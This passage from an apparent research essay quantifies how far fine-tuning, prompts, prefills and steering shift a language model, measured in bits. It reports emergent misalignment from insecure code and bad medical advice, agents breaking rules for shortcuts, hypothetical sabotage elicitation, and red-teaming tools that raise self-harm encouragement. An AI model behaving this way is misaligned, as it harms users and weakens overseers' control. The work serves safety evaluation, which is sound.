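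$$\mathrm{Retain}(r) = \frac{L_0 - L_r}{L_0 - L_{\mathrm{raw}}}.$$

L₀ is the frozen model's held-out loss, L_raw is the loss with the full adapter, and L_r is the loss with the adapter compressed to r bits per original value. If L₀ is 2.0, L_raw is 1.0 and L_r is 1.1, the compressed adapter retains 90 per cent of the gain from training. The behavioural rate is the size of the smallest file that retains at least 90 per cent of that gain.

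The rate depends on the base model as well as the data. David and colleagues trained seven base models on the same three datasets, and the ranking of the datasets changed from model to model. Tagging financial reports had the lowest rate on six of the models, but mathematics had a lower rate on Qwen2.5-7B. Keeping 90 per cent of the mathematics gain took 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a closely related model specialized in mathematics. The specialized model may have needed more bits because it had less left to gain and what remained was harder to compress, but the loss figures alone aren't enough to confirm this.

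These rates amount to far more than a few bits. A rank-16 adapter for a model of this size has about 40 million values, so 0.41 bits per value comes to about 17 million bits, and 1.03 to about 42 million. This is consistent with *Bits That Count* because the two measures describe the change differently. Someone who has the base model, the training algorithm and the example can exactly reproduce an adapter trained on one short example. A compressor given only the weights can't use that information. David and colleagues accordingly say that their rate depends on the compression method and is not a theoretical minimum.

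Low weight error is a poor guide to whether a compressed model preserves the behaviour. At about one bit per value, a compressor designed to minimize weight error had a slightly lower relative error than plain rounding (0.54 against 0.56), but it retained only 3 per cent of the gain from fine-tuning, compared with 86 per cent for plain rounding. The compressor had saved bits by deleting matrix rows whose removal added little to the weight error but changed the behaviour a lot.

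A better predictor is how far the tester can shrink the whole weight change before the gain disappears. Storing a fraction p of the adapter's directions at one bit per value takes about p bits per original value. This has roughly the same effect as multiplying the weight change by pγ, where γ measures how much one-bit storage shrinks it. If α₉₀ is the smallest multiplier that keeps 90 per cent of the gain, the behavioural rate should be about α₉₀/γ. For example, an adapter with an α₉₀ of 0.3 and a γ of 0.6 would have a rate of about 0.5 bits per value. On 42 adapters from five base models, the rule's typical error was 0.068 bits per value, but David and colleagues formulated the rule after measuring those rates.

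Testers can scale down an adapter to avoid changing the model more than necessary. If the adapter produces the target behaviour just as often at 0.3 of its strength, the full-strength version has probably moved the outputs further than the behaviour required. Measuring the behaviour rate and the KL divergence at several strengths takes no further training and shows which strength has the highest KL efficiency.

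In one experiment, a smaller file did go with a smaller displacement. David and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems paired with worked explanations from other problems. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, fell from 77.6 to 23.7 per cent. Heavily compressing the adapter raised accuracy to 82.9 per cent, above that of the frozen model. On 72 tests outside the training task, the compressed adapter also stayed closer to the frozen model than an adapter trained on correct data. The researchers don't claim that shorter descriptions generally have smaller side effects. Much of the recovery came from shrinking an overly large weight change.

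### Why broad misalignment is easier to train

The evidence on misaligned behaviour suggests the opposite. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on narrowly harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, also starts giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Few people expected this side effect from the training data, and it allows a direct test of whether the easiest change to learn is also the smallest change in behaviour.

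In 2025, researchers fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. The researchers also tried to produce a model that was bad only at medicine. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. The model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad advice, and with enough good advice to remove the general misalignment, it gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time. Penalising KL divergence from the original chat model on non-medical questions produced a model that gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

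The team compared the narrow and general solutions as a single steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. In each form, the general solution achieved a lower loss on the medical training data, typically with a smaller weight change, and random noise in the weights damaged it less. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly misaligned again.

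The general solution, which ordinary fine-tuning had found, was closer to the chat model in its weights than the narrow solution but further away in its outputs. Its KL divergence from the chat model was about twice that of the narrow solution, on both medical and general questions. The two models gave bad medical advice at similar rates, so the narrow model's KL efficiency for that behaviour was roughly twice as high. A tester who fine-tunes a model without a KL penalty may therefore greatly overestimate the KL divergence that a behaviour requires.

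A possible explanation is that a narrow rule needs a test for when to apply, and each mistake in that test adds a lot to the loss. Suppose the narrow model's test misses one medical question in 100, and the model then gives the bad answer a probability of 1 in 1,000. The loss on each missed question is about 10 bits, which adds 0.1 bits to the average. A model that gives bad advice on everything avoids this loss, even though the training data contain only medical questions. This is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why bad medical advice and hostile opinions should belong to the same easily learned change.

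The strength of the penalty also mattered. With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the weight change. Training had evidently moved these models in the direction of general misalignment while keeping the effect too small to show in their answers. Testing them only with the weight change unscaled would have missed this.

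### Adapter rank and misalignment

Training fewer parameters can push a model further into misalignment. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) suspected that low-rank adapters would cause more misalignment than high-rank ones, because an adapter with little room can't build a new skill for writing insecure code and so amplifies a character already present in the model that would write such code. He trained adapters for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 18 ranks between 2 and 512, with three runs at each. The loss on held-out insecure code improved steadily as the rank rose, but misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50 and then fell.

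The result is weak on its own. The misalignment rate was only about 2 per cent, and most of the effect came from two evaluation questions. Cundy also had to store the model at lower precision for ranks above 192, so precision changed along with rank at the upper end. Some misalignment remained even at those ranks, which the hypothesis doesn't predict if a high-rank adapter is close to unconstrained.

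Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a much stronger effect in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. They trained it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. At each rank, they sampled 800 answers to eight questions unrelated to code.

| Training | Values trained (approximate) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 8 million | 10.4% |
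| Rank 8 | 67 million | 7.4% |
| Rank 32 | 268 million | 5.1% |
| Rank 64 | 537 million | 1.3% |
| All weights | 32 billion | 0.3% |

The figure for training all the weights comes from a separate comparison, in which rank 32 gave 3.4 per cent. At higher ranks the model answered more often in code, which could have hidden some misalignment. But among coherent answers in prose, the misaligned share still fell from 15.8 per cent at rank 1 to 3.1 per cent at rank 64.

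The average shift in the model's activations was about 1.75 times as large under full fine-tuning as under the rank-1 adapter, but the directions differed. Drake and Eberstadt calculated a "persona" direction from the difference between the model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The rank-1 adapter moved the activations towards it, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away. The rank-1 adapter caused the most misalignment, even though it trained the fewest parameters and shifted the activations less. These shifts are distances between activations, not KL divergences, but they give another reason not to infer behaviour from the size of a change.

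To test whether the direction causes misalignment, the researchers took it from one version of the model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. Much of what the low-rank adapter needed to produce was apparently in the model before fine-tuning, which would explain why so few parameters were enough.

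The pattern did not appear in the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which showed no peak at low rank and whose misalignment stayed at or below about 2 per cent. The training data also mattered. Bad medical advice made about 22 per cent of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned even when the researchers trained all the weights. Steering the model away from the persona direction while training it on that advice raised the rate from about 24 to about 50 per cent. All these results come from one family of models, and some from a single training run.

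A shorter message probably also went with less misalignment in the case of inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for the bad behaviour and leaves it out at test time. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, it lowered the misalignment caused by insecure code from 4.75 per cent to zero. The instruction should make insecure code less surprising to the model from the start, so the training answers would need fewer bits. But misalignment seems to fall because the model no longer has to change its general character to predict those answers.

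### When few bits are a long way

KL divergence can suggest how likely a behaviour is to appear unprovoked, because it is linked to how often the behaviour ordinarily occurs. Making a model always show a behaviour that the reference policy shows once in a billion answers takes at least 29.9 bits of KL divergence per answer, whatever the method. Message length is not linked to this frequency, so a single 10-bit training example could produce the same change if the model already contained a matching way of behaving.

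Message length helps assess a different risk, that somebody will supply the message. An attacker with access to fine-tuning needs only a few examples to bring out a latent capability. A customer may also supply the message by accident, for example by training a model on thousands of flawed medical answers. For these risks, a small number of bits is alarming however large the KL divergence it causes.

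Suppose one team elicits sabotage with one training example and an EDL of 3 bits, and measures a KL divergence of 25 bits per answer on ordinary coding tasks. Another team needs thousands of examples and an EDL of 50,000 bits, but measures a KL divergence of only 4 bits per answer on the same tasks. If both reach the same behaviour rate, the second result is more worrying for a model that nobody will fine-tune, because it shows that sabotage is within 4 bits of the model's normal behaviour. The first is more worrying if customers can fine-tune the model. Adding the two kinds of bits, or ranking the teams on a single scale, would hide this difference.

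It remains unclear how many bits emergent misalignment takes. The experiments compare ranks, weight changes and behaviour rates, none of which is a message length. EDL would be easy to calculate from the first-pass losses, but it would measure only how much the model had learned about insecure code or bad medical advice. Its test loss comes from more examples of the same kind, so it doesn't measure how the model's answers to other prompts change. To measure that, a tester has to sample those answers and calculate their KL divergence from the reference policy.

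## Converting prompts and steering into bits

A prompt changes the model's input but not its weights, so it is less obvious what a tester should count. The tester could measure the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the prompt, how improbable the prompt is among the inputs that real users write, or the logarithm of the number of prompts tried. All three can be expressed in bits, but they can differ by hundreds of bits for a single prompt.

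### Three costs of a prompt

To calculate the output cost, suppose the tester adds some text s to a request x. The answers to the longer input follow the modified policy, and the answers to x alone follow the reference policy:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s, x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid s, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The tester samples answers with the added text in the prompt, then computes the probability of the same answers without it. The result includes the effect of all the information in the added text. If the added text mentions a customer's name and the answer repeats it, and the model would otherwise have used that name once in 10,000 answers, the name alone adds 13.3 bits. If the tester replaces the request instead of adding to it, the result mostly reflects the change of subject.

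To measure input pressure, the tester should add up the shares of all real inputs that are at least as effective at producing the behaviour, as with optimization power, and convert the total to bits. If 1 real input in 1,000 produces the behaviour at least a fifth of the time, reaching that rate takes about 10 bits of input pressure. Using the probability of the exact wording would overstate the pressure, because every long input is improbable. At 3 bits per word, even an ordinary 60-word question has a probability of 2⁻¹⁸⁰.

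Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a case in which an output is rare only because the inputs that produce it are rare. Their small models always pick the most probable token, so the input determines the output, and the task is to estimate how often a random input leads to a given token. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post on the same work, explains that they tested only input distributions in which each token is drawn independently. These inputs are strings of unrelated words, very different from what users write.

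A developer can estimate the real distribution of prompts from usage logs, but an outside tester needs a substitute. Li and colleagues used a language model's probabilities and penalized their investigator for prompts with low probability. Their ideal investigator produces prompts in proportion to p(x) × p(y | x), the probability of the prompt times the probability of the target response given that prompt. The negative logarithm of this product is the bits for the prompt plus the bits for the response, so the investigator produces prompts with a lower total more often. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for categories of query, rather than single strings, that are general enough to come up in deployment. A developer could count how often each category appears in the logs.

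A search over N prompts counts as log₂ N bits. If the tester draws prompts at random from real inputs and keeps the most effective, this is close to the number of bits given by how rare such an effective input is, since the best of 1,000 random inputs is typically in about the top thousandth. But most searches aren't random. A tester who revises each prompt after seeing the last result may find in 200 attempts a prompt that random drawing would take a billion attempts to match. A tester who copies a known prompt from a website needs one attempt, however long its inventor searched.

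The table compares three hypothetical pushes. In the first two, the output cost is assumed to be 12 bits.

| Push | Output cost | Input cost | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phrasing as effective as the best 1 in 1,000 real inputs, found at the first attempt | 12 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| A string of 20 random tokens, found after 100,000 attempts | 12 bits | Possibly hundreds of bits | 16.6 bits |
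| A prefill with a probability of 1 in a million, written by hand | 19.9 bits | Infinite if users can't prefill | 0 bits |

Only the output measure is directly comparable with the KL divergence of a fine-tuned model. The input measure is more relevant to whether ordinary use will elicit the behaviour, and the search measure is more relevant to how much work an attacker would have to do.

### Prefills

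In a prefill, the tester writes the opening of the answer and the model continues from there. This gives the same distribution of answers as sampling from the reference policy and keeping only those that begin with that opening, so the KL divergence from the reference policy is exactly minus the logarithm of the opening's probability. The divergence is 19.9 bits for an opening that the model would write once in a million answers. The tester can calculate the divergence from the token probabilities without drawing any samples.

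All of the divergence falls on the prefilled tokens. After them, the model continues as it would if it had written them itself, so every later token has a log-ratio of zero. A tester who leaves the prefill out of the calculation because the model didn't write it will report a KL divergence of zero when the true value is 20 bits.

Prefills can waste much of their KL divergence by forcing one exact wording when many other openings would also have led to the behaviour. Suppose the reference policy shows the behaviour once in 1,000 answers, and the million-to-one prefill raises the rate to 90 per cent. The minimum KL for that rise is 8.5 bits, but the prefill has a KL of 19.9 bits, so its KL efficiency is 43 per cent.

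### Whether a prompt pushes the model at all

A policy gives a distribution over outputs for each input, so strictly speaking a new user message doesn't change the policy. The tester has only selected an input on which the model already produced the observed behavior. A system prompt is a setting of the deployed system, so changing it does change the policy. The same sentence could therefore count as zero bits in the user's message and 12 bits in the system prompt, although the model receives both as text.

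We can avoid this inconsistency by measuring inputs and outputs together. Let P be the distribution of inputs in deployment and q the distribution of inputs that the tester uses. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the two joint distributions is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

The second term is zero if the tester only chooses prompts, and the first is zero if the tester fine-tunes the model and tests it on ordinary inputs. The minimum KL applies to the sum of the two terms. So if the behaviour occurs in one in a million ordinary conversations, raising its rate to one half takes at least 9.0 bits, whether the tester changes the prompts, the model or both.

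This treats the prompt as a shift in the distribution of inputs, which seems the right view for a safety case about ordinary use. Suppose a category of query makes up 1 in 5,000 real inputs, and the model misbehaves on 2 per cent of them. Testing only on that category takes 12.3 bits. In ordinary use, the category produces one case of misbehaviour per 250,000 queries, or four a day for a service that answers a million queries a day. The accuracy of the calculation depends on how well the tester knows P, which changes as people find new uses for a model.

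Bits don't measure whether the prompt asked for the behaviour. When a model lies because a user told it to play a liar, the lie is weak evidence about what the model would do unasked, even if the request is common. Some evaluations correct for this. The judge in the BLOOM-WILT experiments, for example, gives a lower score when the simulated user directly instructs the model to misbehave.

More forceful wording doesn't necessarily apply more pressure. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) placed language-model agents in simulated tool environments where breaking a rule offered a useful shortcut. Making the shortcut more useful, or indispensable, increased violations more than raising the task's stakes or threatening the agent's existence did. Making the wording more dramatic may therefore barely change the behaviour rate, even when a small change to the available options would change it a lot.

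### How long a prompt has to be

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, connect the length of a prompt to KL divergence. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt, and safety training presumably makes it very small. A prompt acts as evidence about which component is producing the text. If the tester gives the model sentences typical of the bad component, each sentence is, on average, more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and the average log-ratio is a KL divergence. Wolf and colleagues assume that this divergence always exceeds some β nats per sentence. Each sentence then adds more than β to the log-odds of the bad component, on average, so the two components become equally likely after at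 most about ln(1/α)/β sentences.

Their theorem makes this precise. If a behaviour score runs from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and the bad component's expected score never exceeds a negative number γ, then some prompt lowers the whole model's expected score to below γ + ε. A prompt of this length is enough:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right) \text{ sentences}.$$

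With ln(1/α) at 18, β at 6 and ε at 0.1, the required prompt length is 3.6 sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats, or a little over one sentence. Drawing 1,000 answers and showing the user the best-behaved one adds the same amount, because best-of-n adds ln n to the sum in brackets. A protective system prompt raises the required length roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, so a user has to write more to outweigh them.

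The mixture also limits the KL divergence of the bad component from the whole model. The model gives any text at least α times the probability that the bad component gives it, so this divergence is at most ln(1/α), however long the text is. Wolf and colleagues put ln(1/α) between 18 and 30 nats, or 26 to 43 bits, for the Llama models they tested. The limit covers the prompt and the answer together, but it is relative to text that the model itself would write, which may differ a lot from what users write.

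The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B's chat version to behave badly, as a stand-in for the bad component, and fed its text to the original chat model. The KL divergence between the two models fell over the first three sentences, at a rate that implied ln(1/α)/β was about 3. The chat model lost its alignment after a similar number of sentences, and a protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

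The agreement is encouraging, but the parameters are rough. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned copy isn't a true component of the chat model. Comparing the two models directly gave a β of about 20 nats. At that value, three sentences would put ln(1/α) at 60, twice the top of the estimated range. The theorem also assumes that no prompt could make the bad component behave well, which is a strong assumption about any real model.

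Safety training may have two opposing effects on the required prompt length. In the same experiment on a pretrained model, β was about a fifth of its value for the chat model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. Suppose training reduces α from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million and makes β five times as large. The log-odds to overcome are then four times as large, but each sentence of the prompt overcomes five times as much, so the required length, ln(1/α)/β, falls by a fifth even though the behaviour is rarer.

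### Forecasting from the most effective prompts

Few testers can try as many prompts as a model will receive in deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to eliciting a given behaviour. They start with each prompt's elicitation probability, which is how often the model shows the behaviour when given that prompt.

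The forecast uses the upper tail of these probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that 1 in n prompts reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity among the tested prompts. Extreme-value theory suggests that the points should lie near a straight line, which the researchers extend to larger n. Along a straight line, the number of bits, −log₂ Q(n), shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

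Suppose a tester finds that 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. The bits of output optimization needed to make the behaviour certain have then fallen from 19.9 to 13.3, or to two-thirds of the original value. The rows from 10,000 onwards are extrapolations using the same factor.

| Prompt's rarity | Input cost | Elicitation probability | Output cost | Sum |
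|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.0001% | 19.9 bits | 26.6 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 0.01% | 13.3 bits | 23.3 bits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 0.2% | 8.9 bits | 22.1 bits |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 1.7% | 5.9 bits | 22.5 bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 6.5% | 3.9 bits | 23.9 bits |

The line gives the exchange rate between input bits and output bits. Their sum is lowest where the behaviour is most likely to occur in practice. Here, those are prompts with a rarity of around 1 in 10,000, although each elicits the behaviour only about once in 500 answers. Rarer prompts are more effective, but users write them so seldom that they produce the behaviour less often overall. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to elicit the behaviour.

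The tail-based forecasts were tested on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or 5.6 bits, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The bell-curve method also underestimated the risk in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the tail method.

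Most of these tests used the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated sampling and counted any answer that contained a key term, and its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method also worked for a model's misaligned choices under different system prompts, though the researchers caution that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions might not match behaviour on open-ended tasks.

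The forecasts assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model. They also depend on just ten prompts. Jones and colleagues see prompt optimization as a different trade-off, because it can find cases too rare to ever come up and can miss common ones if it searches in the wrong place.

### The propensity bound

Even the best prompts in a test may elicit a behaviour too rarely for sampling to estimate its probability. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addressed this with the propensity bound. According to the lab's profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the bound gives a lower limit on how often, and how much, a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language. Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce explains in a talk that the bound helps the lab train investigator models by reinforcement learning.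 A rare behaviour gives these models almost no reward to learn from, and sampling from a separate proposal model provides a smoother reward.

Jensen's inequality is enough to derive a bound with these properties, though Transluce's own formula may differ in form. Let r(y) be a score above 0 and up to 1 for how well response y meets the criteria, and let q be any proposal that produces only responses the reference policy could also produce. We can write the reference policy's expected score as an average over the proposal's responses, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

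$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(y)] \;\ge\; \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, r(y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\ln r(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

If the proposal always shows a yes-or-no behaviour, the first term on the right is zero, and the behaviour's rate a under the reference policy is at least 2 to the power of minus the KL divergence in bits. A KL divergence of 15 bits therefore means that the rate is at least 1 in 32,768. The bound follows from the minimum KL needed to make the behaviour certain, which is −log₂ a bits. If a proposal does it with 15 bits, −log₂ a can't be more than 15.

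If a proposal sometimes fails, the tester can still get a bound by averaging the log-ratios of the successes alone and adding the logarithm of one over the success rate. If half of the responses succeed and their average log-ratio is 12 bits, the bound is 13 bits, or a probability of 1 in 8,192. A prefill gives a cruder bound. If an opening has a probability of one in a million and leads to the behaviour 90 per cent of the time, the reference rate must be at least 9 in 10 million.

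The gap between the bound and the true rate is the part of the KL divergence that comes from features unrelated to the behaviour. A proposal that always misbehaves in the same words gives a valid bound, but one that may be far below the true rate. The average over a limited number of samples is only an estimate, so the tester should report its margin of error.

The logarithm makes the reward smoother. If a revised prompt makes a behaviour 30 times as likely, raising it from about 1 in a billion to 1 in 30 million, a thousand direct samples will show no hits before or after the revision. But the bound could rise by up to 4.9 bits, and the investigator can learn from that increase.

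The propensity bound can reveal danger, but a safety case can't use it to argue that a model is safe, because a poor bound may mean either that the behaviour is rare or that the proposal is bad. The bound also applies only to the prompt it was computed for. Schwettmann says in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the investigators learn which situations elicit a behaviour but not how likely those situations are in the real world, and that Transluce is building simulated users partly for this reason. In the terms used above, the bound limits the output cost but leaves the input cost unknown.

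### Steering

Steering changes the model's answers on every input, so the tester can measure it the same way as fine-tuning. The tester picks a set of prompts and a coefficient, samples answers from the steered model, and sums each answer's per-token log-ratios against the unsteered model. The average of these sums is the KL divergence, and a judge's verdicts on the same answers give the behaviour rate. Repeating this at several coefficients produces a curve for each quantity.

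Since steering already requires access to the model's internals, the tester can use the lower-variance estimator of Amini and colleagues. Software for running language models normally stores activations for earlier tokens, and the tester can easily reuse those from the steered run by mistake, which leaves the supposedly unsteered model partly steered.

The steering coefficient α is a poor unit, as a small example shows. In the simplified model, steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM) and rescales. Suppose the first token of the answer decides what the language model does. The token that leads to the behaviour has M = 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, and all other tokens have M = 0.

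| Coefficient | Probability of the token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 bits |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.11 bits |
| 4 | 35.5% | 1.43 bits |
| 8 | 96.8% | 6.23 bits |
| 16 | 99.999% | 6.64 bits |

Doubling the coefficient from 4 to 8 adds 4.8 bits, but doubling it again adds only 0.4, because the token is already almost certain. In this example, the KL efficiency is 100 per cent at every coefficient, since steering leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged.

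A real steering vector also affects tokens unrelated to the behaviour, and the KL divergence can keep rising after the behaviour rate has peaked. Suppose a behaviour has a reference rate of 1 in 1,000. At a coefficient of 4, the tester measures a rate of 50 per cent and a KL divergence of 11 bits. At 8, many of the answers become incoherent, so the rate falls to 20 per cent while the divergence rises to 90 bits. The KL efficiency drops from 36 to 1.4 per cent. The test at 4 reveals more about the model, even though the higher divergence at 8 makes that test sound more severe. With well-chosen settings, the log-ratios can also help to estimate the reference rate, as they did when Angell and colleagues used steered models for importance sampling.

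The KL divergence doesn't count the data used to find the steering vector. Testers usually calculate a vector by comparing activations on examples that show the behaviour with activations on examples that don't. If the behaviour is rare, someone first has to produce examples of it. Drake and Eberstadt calculated their persona direction from misaligned answers, which they collected from a model they had already fine-tuned to give them. A report that mentions only the steering would omit that fine-tuning. The information in the examples is closer to the message length of fine-tuning than to KL divergence, so the tester should list it separately instead of adding it to the total.

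Choosing the layer and the coefficient is a search too. Trying 30 layers with 10 coefficients each gives 300 combinations, which counts as 8.2 bits of search. If the tester picks the best combination on the same prompts used for the final measurement, the measured behaviour rate will probably be too high, so it is better to choose on one set of prompts and measure on another.

### Mixing next-token distributions

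A tester can also shift a model's outputs without editing its activations, by combining two next-token distributions as the model writes. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) combines the target model's ordinary distribution with the same model's distribution under a prompt that encourages the behaviour. Its LogitTilt component favours tokens that are fairly probable under both distributions and excludes any that are too unlikely under the ordinary one. A strength parameter sets how much the prompted distribution counts.

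Skapars and Manino built the method on BLOOM, an automated auditing tool. In Anthropic's description, an agent plays the user and simulates any tool responses, and a judge model scores the transcript. Skapars and Manino added LogitTilt on the output side and G-PAIR on the input side. G-PAIR revises the simulated user's strategy using earlier scores. WILT combines LogitTilt and G-PAIR. The researchers tested four models with about 3 to 4.5 billion parameters on eight behaviours, including one harmless control. Each test used 100 scenarios with three exchanges each.

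The table shows the paper's main comparison, which tests how much Qwen3.5-4B encourages self-harm. Behaviour presence is the judge's average score as a percentage of the maximum. The last two columns show averages of the probabilities that the unmodified model gives to the tokens in the answers. All methods except the single attempt had about the same computing budget.

| Method | What it changes | Behaviour presence | Arithmetic mean probability | Geometric mean probability |
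|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BLOOM, one attempt | Nothing | 23.5% | 50.4% | 26.8% |
| Plain BLOOM, best-of-n | Selection only | 51.0% | 51.1% | 27.5% |
| BEAST-in | Input | 31.7% | 51.5% | 28.0% |
| FLRT | Input | 33.5% | 49.6% | 25.8% |
| G-PAIR | Input | 66.2% | 51.4% | 27.6% |
| BEAST-out | Output | 51.3% | 47.1% | 21.6% |
| TokenBias | Output | 64.7% | 50.4% | 24.8% |
| LogitTilt | Output | 99.5% | 54.4% | 37.1% |
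| WILT | Both | 100.0% | 56.0% | 40.0% |

WILT raised the presence of the behaviour to the maximum while producing text to which the original model assigns a higher probability than to its own ordinary answers. It scored higher than plain BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. It also changed which models looked safe. On three of the behaviours, Qwen3.5-4B scored more than 30 points lower than Llama-3.2-3B under plain BLOOM, but the two were equally bad under WILT.

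Part of the pattern in the probability columns comes from selection. When a method produced several transcripts per scenario, Skapars and Manino kept one, favouring high behaviour presence but requiring an output probability at least as high as plain BLOOM's. Readers also can't calculate a minimum KL from behaviour presence, because it isn't a behaviour rate. A presence of 51 per cent could mean that half of the answers got full marks or that all of them got about half marks.

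The high token probabilities don't show that WILT pushes the model only slightly. The single attempt with plain BLOOM uses the unmodified model's own answers, so its output KL is exactly zero, yet its geometric mean token probability is only 26.8 per cent. WILT has a higher mean and a KL divergence above zero, so average token probability can't be used to rank the two methods by how far they moved the model.

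This is because the geometric mean provides only one of the two quantities in a KL divergence. Minus its base-2 logarithm is roughly the cross-entropy, the average number of bits that the unmodified model needs per token of the answer. To get the KL divergence, the tester has to subtract the modified policy's own entropy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[-\log \pi(y \mid x)].$$

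For WILT, the cross-entropy is about 1.3 bits per token. If the tilted policy has an entropy of 1.2 bits per token, a 200-token answer has a KL divergence of about 24 bits. If its entropy is 0.9 bits per token, the divergence is about 84 bits. Mixing the distributions tends to concentrate probability on tokens that were already likely, which lowers both the cross-entropy and the entropy. The extreme case is a model that always picks the most probable token. Its text looks very natural, but its entropy is zero, so its KL divergence equals its cross-entropy.

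The arithmetic mean of the token probabilities is even less informative, because it barely changes when a token is very unlikely. If one token in a 100-token answer drops from a probability of 50 per cent to one in a million, the mean falls by half a percentage point, while the answer's surprisal under the original model rises by 19 bits.

A tester using LogitTilt could measure the KL divergence with little extra work, since the method already calculates the original and mixed distributions at every token. Summing the exact divergence at each token over the answer gives the total for the mixing. Choosing one transcript from several adds to this total, so the tester can average the log-ratios over the chosen transcripts and add at most log₂ n bits for choosing among n candidates, which is 2.3 bits for LogitTilt's five rounds.

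Skapars and Manino provide another way to calculate bits. For six combinations of model and behaviour, they counted how many ordinary answers plain BLOOM needed before its best one matched the average score of a single LogitTilt answer. The number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. By the best-of-n formula, the KL divergence is at most 2.1 bits for 11 answers and 8.4 bits for 898. The gap in scores did not predict the number of answers needed. On Qwen3.5-4B, political bias and encouragement of self-harm had similar gaps of 48 and 44 points, but matching LogitTilt took 63 answers for the first and 898 for the second.

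These figures are for the sampling that reached the same score, and LogitTilt's own KL divergence could be much higher. Skapars and Manino found that the high-scoring answers from ordinary sampling differed from LogitTilt's, and that the mixing did not raise the probability of all high-scoring answers equally. Some of LogitTilt's KL divergence therefore came from favouring certain answers that show the behaviour over others, which lowers its KL efficiency.

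The same uneven effect can make estimates of how often the unmodified model misbehaves inaccurate. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* mixes the unmodified model with a second model, measures the failure rate at mixtures where failures are common, and extrapolates back to the unmodified model. The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with the mixing weight, a relationship the post describes as empirical and which may not hold in other settings.

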